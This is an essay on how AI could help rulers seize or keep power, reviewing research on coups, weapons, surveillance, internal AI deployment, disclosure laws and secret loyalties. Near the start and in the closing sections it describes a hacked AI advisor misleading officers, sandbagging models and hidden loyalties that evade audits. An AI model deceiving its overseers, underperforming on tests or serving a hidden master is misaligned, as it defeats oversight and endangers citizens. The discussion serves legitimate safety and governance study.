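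Loyal robots would have removed that doubt. If Singh is right, a ruler could benefit from AI long before it replaced most of the army, because a small force that was certain to act could convince human officers that resistance was hopeless. AI could also replace the captured radio station. In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack an AI system that most officers consult for advice and have it tell them all at once that the coup has broad military support.

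Critics think Singh goes too far in dismissing beliefs and loyalties. Orbach points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that the sample leaves out coups before 1950. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed soldiers would not follow the plotters while he was alive, and the attempt collapsed once it became clear he had survived. In Japan in February 1936, the emperor's explicit order to suppress a revolt turned the army against it. Turkish plotters seized a major television station in 2016, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that one of Singh's own cases failed because officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters.

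These cases fit a modified version of Singh's theory, in which officers' ideas about who has the right to rule help them predict what other officers will do. This would also explain why coups are so rare in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An army of machines would have this loyalty and expectation only if someone built them in.

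### Mass armies and political rights

If dependence on soldiers limits rulers, rulers should concede more when they need more soldiers. We can check this against the growth of European armies. According to Rouanet and Piano, the average army of western Europe's great powers doubled between the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, then tripled by the nineteenth.

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, attribute much of the nineteenth-century growth in army size to railways, which allowed states to field and support far larger forces. In data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, they found little evidence that the French Revolution was a turning point in levels of mobilisation. They argue that in the late twentieth century, weapons that could strike precisely from a distance made mass armies less desirable.

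Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) summarises work by the economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni on what rulers did to get people to fight. From the late eighteenth century, states replaced mercenaries with conscripts. Elites, who now needed the population to fight, began to provide public goods and took less for themselves. They also tried to make the population more uniform and change what people believed through nation-building.

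Hariri and Wingender argue in *The Perils of Modern Arms* that European rulers made political concessions because they needed money as well as soldiers. Mass armies needed bureaucracies to collect taxes, recruit conscripts and manage supplies. To pay for all this, rulers granted legal rights to their creditors and gave representation in return for taxes and conscription. In the nineteenth century, they extended the vote under the threat of revolution. Tanks and aircraft later did more damage per soldier and per unit of money, which weakened the link between military service and representation.

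Rights can outlast a state's need for soldiers. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, but neither took the vote away from the people it no longer drafted. One explanation is that rights, once granted, create courts, parties and habits that defend them. Another is that both governments still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers. Advanced AI could show which explanation is right, because it might remove the economic need as well as the military one. Many rulers lost power through miscalculation, not through a deliberate bargain with soldiers, so the need for troops can explain only part of how democracy spread.

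### What better weapons did for autocrats

Hariri and Wingender also tested directly whether weapons that make soldiers more effective help rulers resist democracy. For Hariri and Wingender (2023), in *Jumping the Gun*, they collected data on the spread of 29 military technologies, from muskets to combat helicopters, and covered all independent countries from 1820 to 2010. They measured a country's level of arms technology by counting how many of these it had adopted:

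$$I_{it}=\sum_j d_{ijt}$$

Here $d_{ijt}$ equals 1 if country $i$ in year $t$ used technology $j$ or a more advanced one in the same category, and 0 otherwise. A country that moved from muskets to assault rifles therefore kept its points for muskets.

Comparing well-armed and poorly armed autocracies could be misleading. A ruler who expects an uprising may buy more weapons, which would make weapons look less useful than they are. Richer countries can afford better weapons but may also face stronger demands for democracy. The study therefore used an instrumental variable, a source of variation in weapons that should have no other connection with democratisation. It predicted each country's weapons from those that other countries had adopted, giving nearby countries more weight. If rulers whose location led them to acquire weapons early also faced fewer successful demands for democracy, the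 weapons were probably part of the cause.

This reasoning requires the demanding assumption that other countries' weapons affect a country's chance of democratisation only through their effect on its own weapons. A neighbour's new tanks may raise the risk of war, which could change domestic politics even if the country bought no tanks itself.

The University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* found that the spread of these technologies impeded democratisation. It reports that the chance of a democratic transition is now about 1.3 percentage points a year lower in the autocracies with the most advanced weapons than in those with the least advanced. For illustration, if the yearly chance were 2% in the worst-armed autocracies and 0.7% in the best-armed, about 33% of the worst-armed would become democracies within 20 years, compared with about 13%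 of the best-armed.

Advanced weapons seem to hinder democratisation by helping autocracies defeat popular movements, and such movements contributed to two in three democratisations in the period. In their 2025 update, Hariri and Wingender divided autocracies by whether their weapons were more or less advanced than the median, after allowing for income and other differences. In the group with less advanced weapons, the start of a resistance movement raised the chance of democratisation a year later by 15 percentage points. The effect in the other group was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the overall difference between the two groups arose before the Second World War and after 1989, so something else may have mattered more during the Cold War.

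Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, re-ran the study giving less weight to old technologies, and also re-ran it leaving out one country, decade or region at a time. The main results held, although some coefficients became less statistically significant under the new weights. To support the assumption behind its instrument, the original study had presented evidence that the instrument was unrelated to income, trade, wars and military disputes. Sen and colleagues randomly shuffled the instrument 1,000 times and found relationships as strong as the real ones in at most 21 of the shuffles, which suggests that the instrument was related to these things. They cautioned that limited computing power had forced them to use a simplified version of the test.

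There is good evidence that better-armed autocracies democratise less, and somewhat weaker evidence that the weapons are the reason. This result may not extend to AI. Every weapon in the data reduced the number of soldiers a ruler needed to control a crowd, but none reduced it to zero, so the data cannot show how much would change if a ruler needed no soldiers.

Better weapons also did little to help rulers administer their countries. Outside Western Europe, countries typically acquired modern weapons while their economies were still far behind, which JOP Blog's *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness* calls a "coercive imbalance". Hariri and Wingender associate this imbalance with more repression, corrupt and inept bureaucracies, and less investment in work such as censuses. In Michael Mann's terms, weapons gave these rulers despotic power without much infrastructural power.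 AI could differ from weapons because rulers might use the same technology to suppress protests and to run the tax office.

### Guardians who might turn on the ruler

Advanced weapons reduced every form of regime change that Hariri and Wingender studied except military coups. Forces strong enough to protect a ruler are also strong enough to depose him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. For example, officers can use a ruler's helicopters against him as well as against protesters.

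In *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni model an unelected elite that needs a strong army to repress opponents, but the army may set up a regime of its own. To prevent this, the elite has to offer high wages and policy concessions, which makes repression more expensive. A reliably obedient AI force would need neither wages nor concessions, so it would make repression cheaper and safer for the ruler.

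The political scientists Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev argued in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), contrary to the usual reasoning, that a serious foreign threat should make an army more loyal. An army that overthrows its government has to defeat the government's enemies itself, so the stronger those enemies are, the less attractive a coup becomes. In their model, the risk of a coup comes from disagreement about the threat. If the generals think the enemy is weaker than the ruler does, the ruler will overestimate their loyalty.

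If McMahon and Slantchev are right, AI soldiers would do less to protect rulers from coups than the traditional view implies. A ruler with dangerous foreign enemies could already rely on human officers, provided that they and the ruler saw the danger in the same way. AI soldiers would help more if the ruler had few foreign enemies, because the generals would then have less to fear from taking over. But this argument is only about coups. Soldiers who would never stage one may still refuse to shoot at their neighbours, and AI could remove that restraint in any country.

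### The people a ruler would still need

A ruler who replaced soldiers with machines would still depend on the people who train the AI, run the data centres, make the chips and repair the robots. These people could refuse to maintain a system, switch it off or secretly make it loyal to someone else. If the ruler bought the AI from abroad, a foreign company or government could also stop supplying it.

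The earlier calculation applies to them too. If a ruler depends on three engineers and each complies with probability 0.8, there is a 49% chance that at least one refuses. To reduce that to 5%, the ruler would need each engineer to comply with probability 0.98. A ruler can pay, watch or threaten three people much more easily than 20,000, but a specialist whom nobody can replace has more bargaining power than an ordinary soldier.

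Forethought expects AI to take over much of this work too, including AI research. The ruler would then still depend on people until machines could also build and maintain the physical equipment. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 with mass production. But robots would need much better skills before an hour of their work could replace an hour of a technician's.

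Officers and officials would have to approve, install and test the systems meant to replace them, so they could refuse while the ruler still needed them. But they would struggle to coordinate. An official who objects alone may lose a job without stopping the automation, and each step may seem too small to justify a collective refusal. A crisis would make refusal harder, because those who wanted to delay could appear to be endangering the country.

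Rulers also need ordinary workers. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government after widespread dissatisfaction, because the country could not function well without the rest of society's cooperation. With enough capable AI and robots, a government could keep the power on and the ports open during a general strike. It could also live on taxes from a few AI companies. It might then care less whether its citizens prospered, although it would depend on those companies. Forethought compares this with the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil or mineral revenue tend to become less accountable to citizens.

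Current AI models would be poor tools for an absolute ruler because they sometimes refuse or misunderstand orders, and outsiders can sometimes talk them into breaking their rules. This unreliability could protect citizens if a model refused an unlawful order, but it could also harm them if a model controlling a weapon misunderstood its orders. A cautious ruler would hesitate to rely on such a model, but one who wrongly believed it was reliable might use it to seize power and then lose control of it.

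### AI that obeys the law and armies with several suppliers

The most direct remedy is to train AI systems to put the law above any leader. Forethought recommends that AI in government and the military follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, even when a senior official insists that the order is legal. It also suggests that AI systems alert independent bodies if someone asks for such help. More tentatively, it proposes a stricter rule that would forbid fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and leave any domestic uprising to human soldiers.

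Part of the difficulty is deciding what the law requires. In a constitutional crisis, a president, a parliament and a court may each claim that the law supports them. If the AI tries to infer what the people who wrote its rules intended, those people gain enormous power. If it defers to a court, the judges could stage the coup themselves. If it interprets the text alone, someone may find a loophole. Davidson suggests having AI predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith, but people would disagree about what good faith means in the cases that matter. Forethought most firmly advises testing the rules and the systems on as many strange and controversial cases as possible before anyone relies on them.

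Obedience to the law can also entrench the wrong people. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, points out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. An AI army trained to uphold British law in 1776 would have fought the revolution. In a dictatorship where the ruler writes the laws, AI that follows the law perfectly would be almost the same as AI that follows the ruler. Davidson agrees that automating an army would settle in advance which side it takes in future crises, a choice people now make when the crisis comes. Law-following AI therefore offers the most protection where the law already constrains the ruler, and even there a ruler with a large majority may be able to change the law first.

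Another proposal is to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that no single company can corrupt the whole army. Davidson imagines a robot that one company's system controls and another company's system can shut down. The suppliers would also need to use AI from different developers, because if they all designed their robots with the same model, a flaw or hidden loyalty in that model could affect every robot.

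Having several suppliers would do little to stop a head of state who openly demands obedience from all of them. Forethought proposes dividing command instead. Human officers at lower levels could each control a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general would need their cooperation to use a large force. Alternatively, a large force could act only with the approval of several senior officials, and a court could veto unlawful orders. Both arrangements restore the need for human cooperation that automation would remove.

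Divided command is a military risk, since an army that waits for several approvals may lose to one that does not. It also brings back the problem Singh described, because five officials who must approve an order are a weak check if each expects the other four to give in. They would be a stronger check if each could see that the others had refused, and if the machines stayed idle until all five agreed.

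## Surveillance and the survival of regimes

A ruler who no longer needed willing soldiers would still need to know who his opponents were. People who could go to prison for criticising him praise him instead, so the more they fear him, the less he learns from what they say. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the "dictator's dilemma" in 1998 and concluded that dictators have more reason to be afraid as their power grows.

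### The dictator's dilemma

In December 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu addressed a crowd that his officials had hastily assembled in central Bucharest. Tens of thousands of people had cheered him in the same square in 1968, and he seems to have expected the same again. This time the crowd jeered, and within four days he and his wife were dead. Yet his secret police had 450,000 informers, according to *Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl, 2024).

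Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, use Ceauşescu as their example and model the dilemma mathematically. Suppose that people always cheer a popular ruler, and cheer an unpopular one with probability q, which rises with repression. If the ruler first thinks he is popular with probability p, then after hearing cheers he should raise that probability to

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}$$

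If p is 0.5 and q is 0.1, cheers raise the probability to 91%. If q is 0.9, they raise it only to 53%, so the ruler of the harsher regime learns almost nothing from them.

Repression does not always make a ruler less secure, because it also makes it easier for him to send out the security forces. In the model, a very harsh ruler ignores public displays of support and sends out the forces every time, while a mild ruler can believe those displays. The danger is for rulers in between, who may act as if their support is real while their opponents act as if it is not. Ceauşescu trusted his apparent support and was overthrown. Elections that the ruler partly controls can help him, because a victory discourages opponents who would otherwise doubt his popularity.

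Automated surveillance might give regimes another way to learn what people think, by estimating it from their messages, movements and contacts rather than relying on what they say in front of officials.

### From collecting data to punishing people

To protect a ruler in this way, a state has to collect information, identify the people who threaten him and punish them without punishing many others.

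Technology has already made it much cheaper to collect information about citizens. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) cites an estimate that East Germany had one spy for every 66 citizens. Few dictatorships could build such an organisation, but many can buy cameras and monitoring software from abroad. However, people who know that a machine is reading their messages may censor themselves just as they would in front of an informer, so collecting more information can recreate the dilemma.

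Even in China, surveillance still takes a lot of human work. Zhang, Xu and Liu studied a county office responsible for controlling online content and found it short of technology, authority and staff. It coped by outsourcing work, borrowing staff and organising large numbers of people to report posts. In an interview with Cheung (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that Chinese political control depends more on the Communist Party's human networks than on facial recognition and satellite tracking.

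Serious opponents of a regime are hard to identify because they are rare. In a city of ten million people with 1,000 protest organisers, software that correctly classified 99% of organisers and 99% of everyone else would flag 990 organisers and about 100,000 other people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged would be organisers. To reduce the false alarms to 1,000, the software would have to classify 99.99% of ordinary people correctly. More capable AI might come closer to that accuracy by combining many kinds of data, but it would have few past uprisings to learn from.

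A government willing to detain innocent people can rely on much less accurate identification. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in China's Xinjiang region. It collects data with advanced computer vision but selects people for detention using simple rules and arbitrary signs such as facial expressions. The result has been mass detention rather than selective punishment.

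In Moscow, police have used Sfera, a facial-recognition system on the metro, to find people who had protested before. Many reported that police arrested them ahead of large holidays, before any planned protest. Such arrests still depend on officers who can refuse, warn the target or settle a private score. Arresting the wrong people may also turn them and their families against the regime.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* (2026) separates the effect of collecting data from the effect of identifying people. It used 8.2 million street-view images to locate cameras in China and compared them with 136,330 protests. In the most heavily monitored places, cameras reduced protest within about 200 metres, though some protests may have moved slightly further away. Across whole cities, having more cameras was not reliably associated with fewer protests, but having more facial-recognition capacity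 was, especially where cameras were dense. That association may not be causal, since cities that buy facial recognition may differ from others in many ways.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at cause and effect in *AI-tocracy*. They collected 9,267 news reports of protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found about 28,000 that police and other public-security bodies had signed with facial-recognition companies.

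Local police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the administrative level below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of those hired worked at desks.

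Something else might explain both the unrest and the purchases, such as a boom that angers people who lose their land but gives the local government more money to spend. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as an instrument, much as Hariri and Wingender used neighbouring countries' weapons. On a day of protests elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm may affect whether a city has one too, but it has no obvious connection with the police budget. A statistical procedure chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements and their combinations.

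Purchases also rose by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations after unrest that the weather had predicted. This result held after the study controlled for local income and government revenue, in case bad weather affected purchases by damaging the local economy. Weather alone, without unrest elsewhere, did not predict purchases.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later unrest. Like rulers who buy weapons, police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison would mislead. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that usually leads to unrest had a smaller effect where police had already bought more AI. In outline, their model was

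$$\text{unrest}=\beta_1\,\text{AI}+\beta_2\,\text{weather}+\beta_3\,(\text{weather}\times\text{AI})+\text{controls}$$

The estimated effect of the weather on unrest was about 0.92 in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, and about 0.69, a quarter lower, in one with one standard deviation more. Where police had bought both cameras and AI, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools.

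The estimate of a one-quarter reduction is not very precise, and in two of the four versions of the model it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The weather was effectively random, but the amount of AI each police force owned was not, so forces that bought more may have improved in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked whether past unrest, police hiring or local leaders' career incentives could explain the result, and found no sign that they did.

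The contracts also helped the companies. The study followed firms that won their first government contract from a public-security body in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, these firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of these were for commercial customers. The firms had not been growing unusually fast before they won the contracts. Afterwards, they became three times as likely to start exporting. Most of the new products were probably modest improvements, since the study counted software releases and major upgrades without measuring their originality.

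One likely reason for this growth is that police contracts give companies data as well as money. A contract in Heilongjiang province, for example, required a system that covered at least 30 million people. A company can use such data to improve products for shops or banks.

Repression and innovation can therefore reinforce each other. Unrest leads police to buy AI, their contracts help companies develop better software, and that software helps police prevent unrest. Autocracies often discourage innovation because inventors fear that the ruler will take their profits, but rulers have a strong reason to pay for software that helps prevent unrest. If the software worked, however, police would have less reason to buy more of it, and this cycle could slow unless they feared future unrest or other customers replaced them.

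Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its success in AI. We can learn even less about superintelligence from their data. Police can use facial recognition to identify who attended a protest, whereas a far more capable system might identify who was planning one, persuade them to stop, or replace the police altogether. The government's opponents might also have capable AI. Nothing in the data justifies extending the estimates to a prefecture with four standard deviations more police AI than average, where they would imply that the weather had no effect on unrest.

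The study also covers only one country, which the same party ruled throughout. It can show that unrest declined in some prefectures, but not that AI saved a government that would otherwise have fallen.

### Arrests in place of public services

Better information can change how a government treats people who never protest. *To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu, 2020) distinguishes radicals, who strongly oppose a regime, from moderates, who might join a protest if someone else organised it. A government that cannot tell them apart can try to keep the moderates content by providing public services for everyone. Once it can identify the radicals, arresting them may cost less than providing those services.

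Xu tested this theory on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police programme that began with population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras. Counties completed their systems at different times, so Xu compared changes in each county after completion with changes in other counties over the same period (difference-in-differences). Counties with a completed system spent more on public security and arrested more political activists. They also spent less on welfare and agriculture and provided fewer other public goods.

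The comparison would be misleading if counties where unrest was already growing received their systems first. Xu tried to correct for this by controlling for earlier repression and matching similar counties, and the results held. Xu intended the theory for stable dictatorships that do not depend on natural-resource revenue, so it may not apply to an oil state or a regime close to collapse.

If Xu is right, surveillance can make citizens poorer even if they never encounter the police. Fear of mass protest, like the need for mass armies, gave rulers a reason to be generous, and surveillance reduces that fear. Surveillance could also benefit citizens, because a government that knows more about them can fix problems before they cause anger. Frantz and colleagues point out that linking the databases of different agencies can improve public services as well as surveillance. In the Chinese counties,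 however, better information seems to have led to more arrests and fewer services.

### Less protest and longer rule

Frantz and colleagues compared dictatorships around the world and found that those relying more on digital repression had a lower risk of protest. These governments also used torture and political imprisonment more, so digital tools seem to have helped them use violence more effectively, without replacing it. The evidence that digital repression helps dictatorships last longer is weaker, because the association was small and statistically insignificant over the short period that the data covered.

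Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, offer a model in which technology could affect protest and survival differently. A government puts effort r into preventing its opponents from organising, and the opponents put effort p into organising. Prevention succeeds with probability S(r). If it fails, the opponents bring the government down with probability G(p). The chance that the government falls is therefore

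$$[1-S(r)]\,G(p)$$

Better technology makes it easier for opponents to organise and for the government to stop them. The government always responds with more prevention, partly because prevention is easier and partly because it expects better-organised opponents. The opponents may try harder or give up, since organising is easier but they are also more likely to be stopped.

The table shows a simple version of the model, in which S(r) = r, G(p) = p and each side's costs are its effort squared divided by 2t, where t is the level of technology. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real country.

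| Technology (t) | Government's effort (r) | Opponents' effort (p) | Chance the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3% |

In this example, new technology first makes the government less secure and then much more secure. This could help explain why opinions about the internet changed so quickly. In the early 2010s, social media helped protesters overthrow long-serving rulers in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen. Other governments then learned to use the same technology against their opponents. Dragu and Lupu note that activists often see how to use a new technology before governments do, which could give opponents a temporary advantage even if the government gains more in the end.

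In the model, the government increases prevention even if a technology helps only the opposition, because it reacts to the greater threat. More prevention makes human rights records harder to interpret. If police shoot fewer protesters, they may have become less violent or better at stopping protests before they begin.

### When surveillance provokes resistance

Surveillance can make people angry enough to protest, whereas Dragu and Lupu assume that more prevention always makes it harder for opponents to organise. Hager and Krakowski (2022) found that communities in communist Poland that had been exposed to secret police officers were more likely to protest. Choulis and colleagues cite this result, as well as research showing that political imprisonment led to more protest in East Germany.

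Their own study of 111 non-democratic countries between 1962 and 2010 instead found less protest when a country had a secret police force. The estimated reduction was larger than the fall in protest in Poland after communist rule ended. They controlled for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year, but a government may create or abolish a secret police force for reasons that affect protest directly.

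Both findings could be true. All of communist Poland lived under a secret police force, so Hager and Krakowski compared places where people had more contact with it to places where they had less. Such a force might deter protest across a country while angering the communities that see the most of its officers.

If contact with officers causes the anger, digital surveillance may provoke less of it. Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, tested this by giving college students in two regions of China different information about surveillance. Digital surveillance damaged their trust in other people less than surveillance by human agents did. Xu attributes the difference to the fact that no person intrudes into their private lives. Students who read about surveillance may not react like people whose relatives have been arrested because of it,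 so the Polish result could still apply once surveillance leads to punishment.

Surveillance may also lose some of its effect as people get used to it. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that monitoring in China makes people more compliant in everyday life, but that the effect fades as they reconsider how likely they are to face punishment. A government could restore the effect by punishing more people, but that might cause the anger that digital surveillance had avoided.

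### Insiders and unreliable machines

Regime insiders oust most authoritarian leaders, for example in coups, according to *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* (Yoo and Moon, 2025). Cameras in public squares would do little to stop a coup. Frantz and colleagues, however, describe mass protest as the most frequent and destabilising threat to dictatorships today. The two accounts may differ partly because removing a leader does not always end the regime. A general who overthrows a president can leave the party, the army and the secret police much as they were.

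Digital tools can still help a ruler against insiders. China's government often leaves online complaints about local corruption uncensored, which helps it monitor its officials. Yoo and Moon studied 81 authoritarian countries between 2000 and 2014 and found that leaders were more likely to stay in power where their regimes used more online disinformation. They suggest that disinformation helps leaders justify purges and discourages rival elites from organising. But leaders who were already secure may have found it easier to run disinformation campaigns.

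A ruler who watches his colleagues needs someone to run the surveillance. The head of the security service can hide a plot, invent one to get rid of a rival or collect damaging information about the ruler. An AI system that reported directly to the ruler could reduce this dependence, but only if he could trust the system and the people who maintained it.

The legal scholar Scott Veitch argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Hackers and AI agents can attack a state from beyond its borders. Dictatorships control people through fear and loyalty, but an autonomous AI system does not fear prison or feel loyalty to the nation or the party. AI may also put many people out of work in countries where the government's claim to rule depends on economic growth.

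The point about hacking applies even to current technology, since a database that helps police find dissidents could help a foreign intelligence service find police officers. The point about loyalty is less convincing, because a ruler only needs an AI system to obey reliably, whether or not it feels loyal, and he can shut down or retrain a disobedient system if he notices in time. Veitch's argument is therefore strongest for AI that is too capable or too widespread for its owners to control. Unemployment could cause unrest, but a state with enough automated police might be able to ignore it.

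### The same tools in democracies

Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems in democracies and autocracies. They followed each through ten stages, from the original idea to its current use, and looked for features that could support authoritarian practices.

| System | Where | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety licence-plate cameras | United States | Tracking vehicles | Expanding |
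| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | Dismantled |
| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Recommending military targets | Reportedly no longer in use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Identifying supposed security threats | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow | Metro payments | Expanding |

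Oversight has been weak under both authoritarian and democratic governments. A 2022 Russian law exempts security and law enforcement agencies from its limits on using biometric data. Britain has no specific law on facial recognition, and police have wide discretion over how they use vans equipped with it. The Israeli military says analysts check Lavender's target recommendations against international law, but investigative reports say they spent only about 20 seconds confirming that a target was male.

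Private companies, neighbourhood associations and police forces use Flock Safety's cameras in more than 6,000 American cities. Police must record why they search the data, but the reasons they give are often too vague to audit. Informal sharing of the data has let federal agencies get around state laws. The sharing shifts some power from state legislatures to federal agencies, and the cameras give a private company a larger role in policing, but neither change shows that incumbents have become harder to vote out.

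Amsterdam shows that a democracy can still correct a mistake. The city tested SlimmeCheck before adopting it fully, and officials abandoned it after finding that it performed worse than the existing process and was more likely to wrongly flag applications from people without Dutch citizenship. Xu notes that the US Congress restricted government surveillance in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed its extent. In both cases, the correction depended on someone making the evidence public.

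The study looked only for features that enable authoritarian practices, leaving features that restrain such practices for later research. This could make democracies and autocracies look more alike than they are. Because the study covers only six systems, with very different purposes, it also cannot show how common these problems are or how much the type of government matters.

The history of Sfera suggests why surveillance in a democracy could matter even if the current government does not abuse it. The Moscow authorities introduced the system to make paying metro fares easier, and by 2022 it had led to the detention of 141 people for taking part in protests. An elected government that wanted to suppress its opponents could likewise use cameras and databases that earlier governments had built for ordinary policing, changing only who could search them and for what purpose.

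## Hiding how capable an AI is and whom it obeys

An AI system running inside a company or a ministry is much less visible to the public than a street camera, which people can see even if they cannot find out who searches its recordings. The system's owners could hide how capable it is, whom it obeys or who may use it. Any one of these can be secret without the others. For example, a government could announce a powerful system and publish a list of its users without knowing that the system obeys someone else.

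### Internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Developers do this with almost every model, because they test models before releasing them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch in 2023. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally six weeks before announcing it in April 2026.

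Six weeks matter fairly little now, but would matter much more if AI progress accelerated. Internal models also tend to have fewer restrictions. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems run code on company servers or start training runs. Someone who has tested only the public version could therefore misjudge the internal version's abilities and permissions.

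An AI system that speeds up AI research is worth more to its developer if competitors cannot use it. Stix and colleagues expect companies to hold back releases for this reason, but competition for customers gives companies a reason to release. Delaney and colleagues report that the time companies spend using models only internally before release has generally become shorter since GPT-4. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners, but it told the public that the model existed and why it was restricting access.

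Developers may also know less than they think about their own systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. On the company's most-used internal platform, monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of their work a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the software flags one or two transcripts per thousand, people read roughly one in a million. Some models might also underperform in tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer misled by those tests could not give a regulator an accurate account of its model's abilities, even if it wanted to.

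### What developers have to disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements. A few state officials might therefore learn that a company has a dangerous internal model, while citizens would know only what the company chose to publish.

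Even those officials would depend heavily on the company. Kwon and Casper point out that the officials receive summaries without the underlying test data, and that the law provides no independent check. A developer must review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law does not define that word. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal government activity, as Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53* explains, so the reports need not reveal much about what a federal agency does with a model.

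New York's RAISE Act has similar rules on internal use. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state's Department of Financial Services will enforce them. Congress has not passed a comparable law, and the federal government has not published its own framework for testing frontier models.

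European law is less clear. The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those it develops and uses solely for scientific research. Its Code of Practice asks developers to describe how they use a model, including to build other models, but binds only the companies that sign it. Kwon and Casper note that the most detailed reports become due when a model goes on the market. If a company never puts a model on the market, regulators might therefore receive little more than the company's general safety plan.

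### Secret loyalty

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its institution while advancing someone else's interests. When an army's robots openly obey the president, people in the army can at least argue about whether the robots should, but they wouldn't know to object if the robots secretly obeyed a company executive or a foreign government.

Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest danger, particularly once they have replaced most of their staff with AI that obeys them. They would have the access and expertise to give a system a hidden loyalty, and few colleagues who might notice. AI systems increasingly help build their successors, so that loyalty could also pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach systems in the government or the army.

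*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper by AI researchers, reports that a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a widely used model can favour a particular person, but not that anyone intended it to. The paper argues that public scrutiny and market pressure may be enough to address loyalties that developers openly document, but that detecting secret ones requires technical methods.

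Methods for detecting an AI model's hidden loyalties are still weak. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that questioning a model usually failed to reveal a secret loyalty, while screening its training data worked better. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country, and had an AI investigator try to identify each model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58% with the best additional tool. These averages cover 14 kinds of behaviour, some as easy to notice as flattery, and the investigator could make ten guesses per attempt.

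The investigator was a fairly small model, so a stronger one might do better. But the models it examined were also far weaker than today's best, and a more capable system might hide its loyalty better. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish models in commercial use from models that researchers had trained to misbehave. Passing such tests is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden loyalty.

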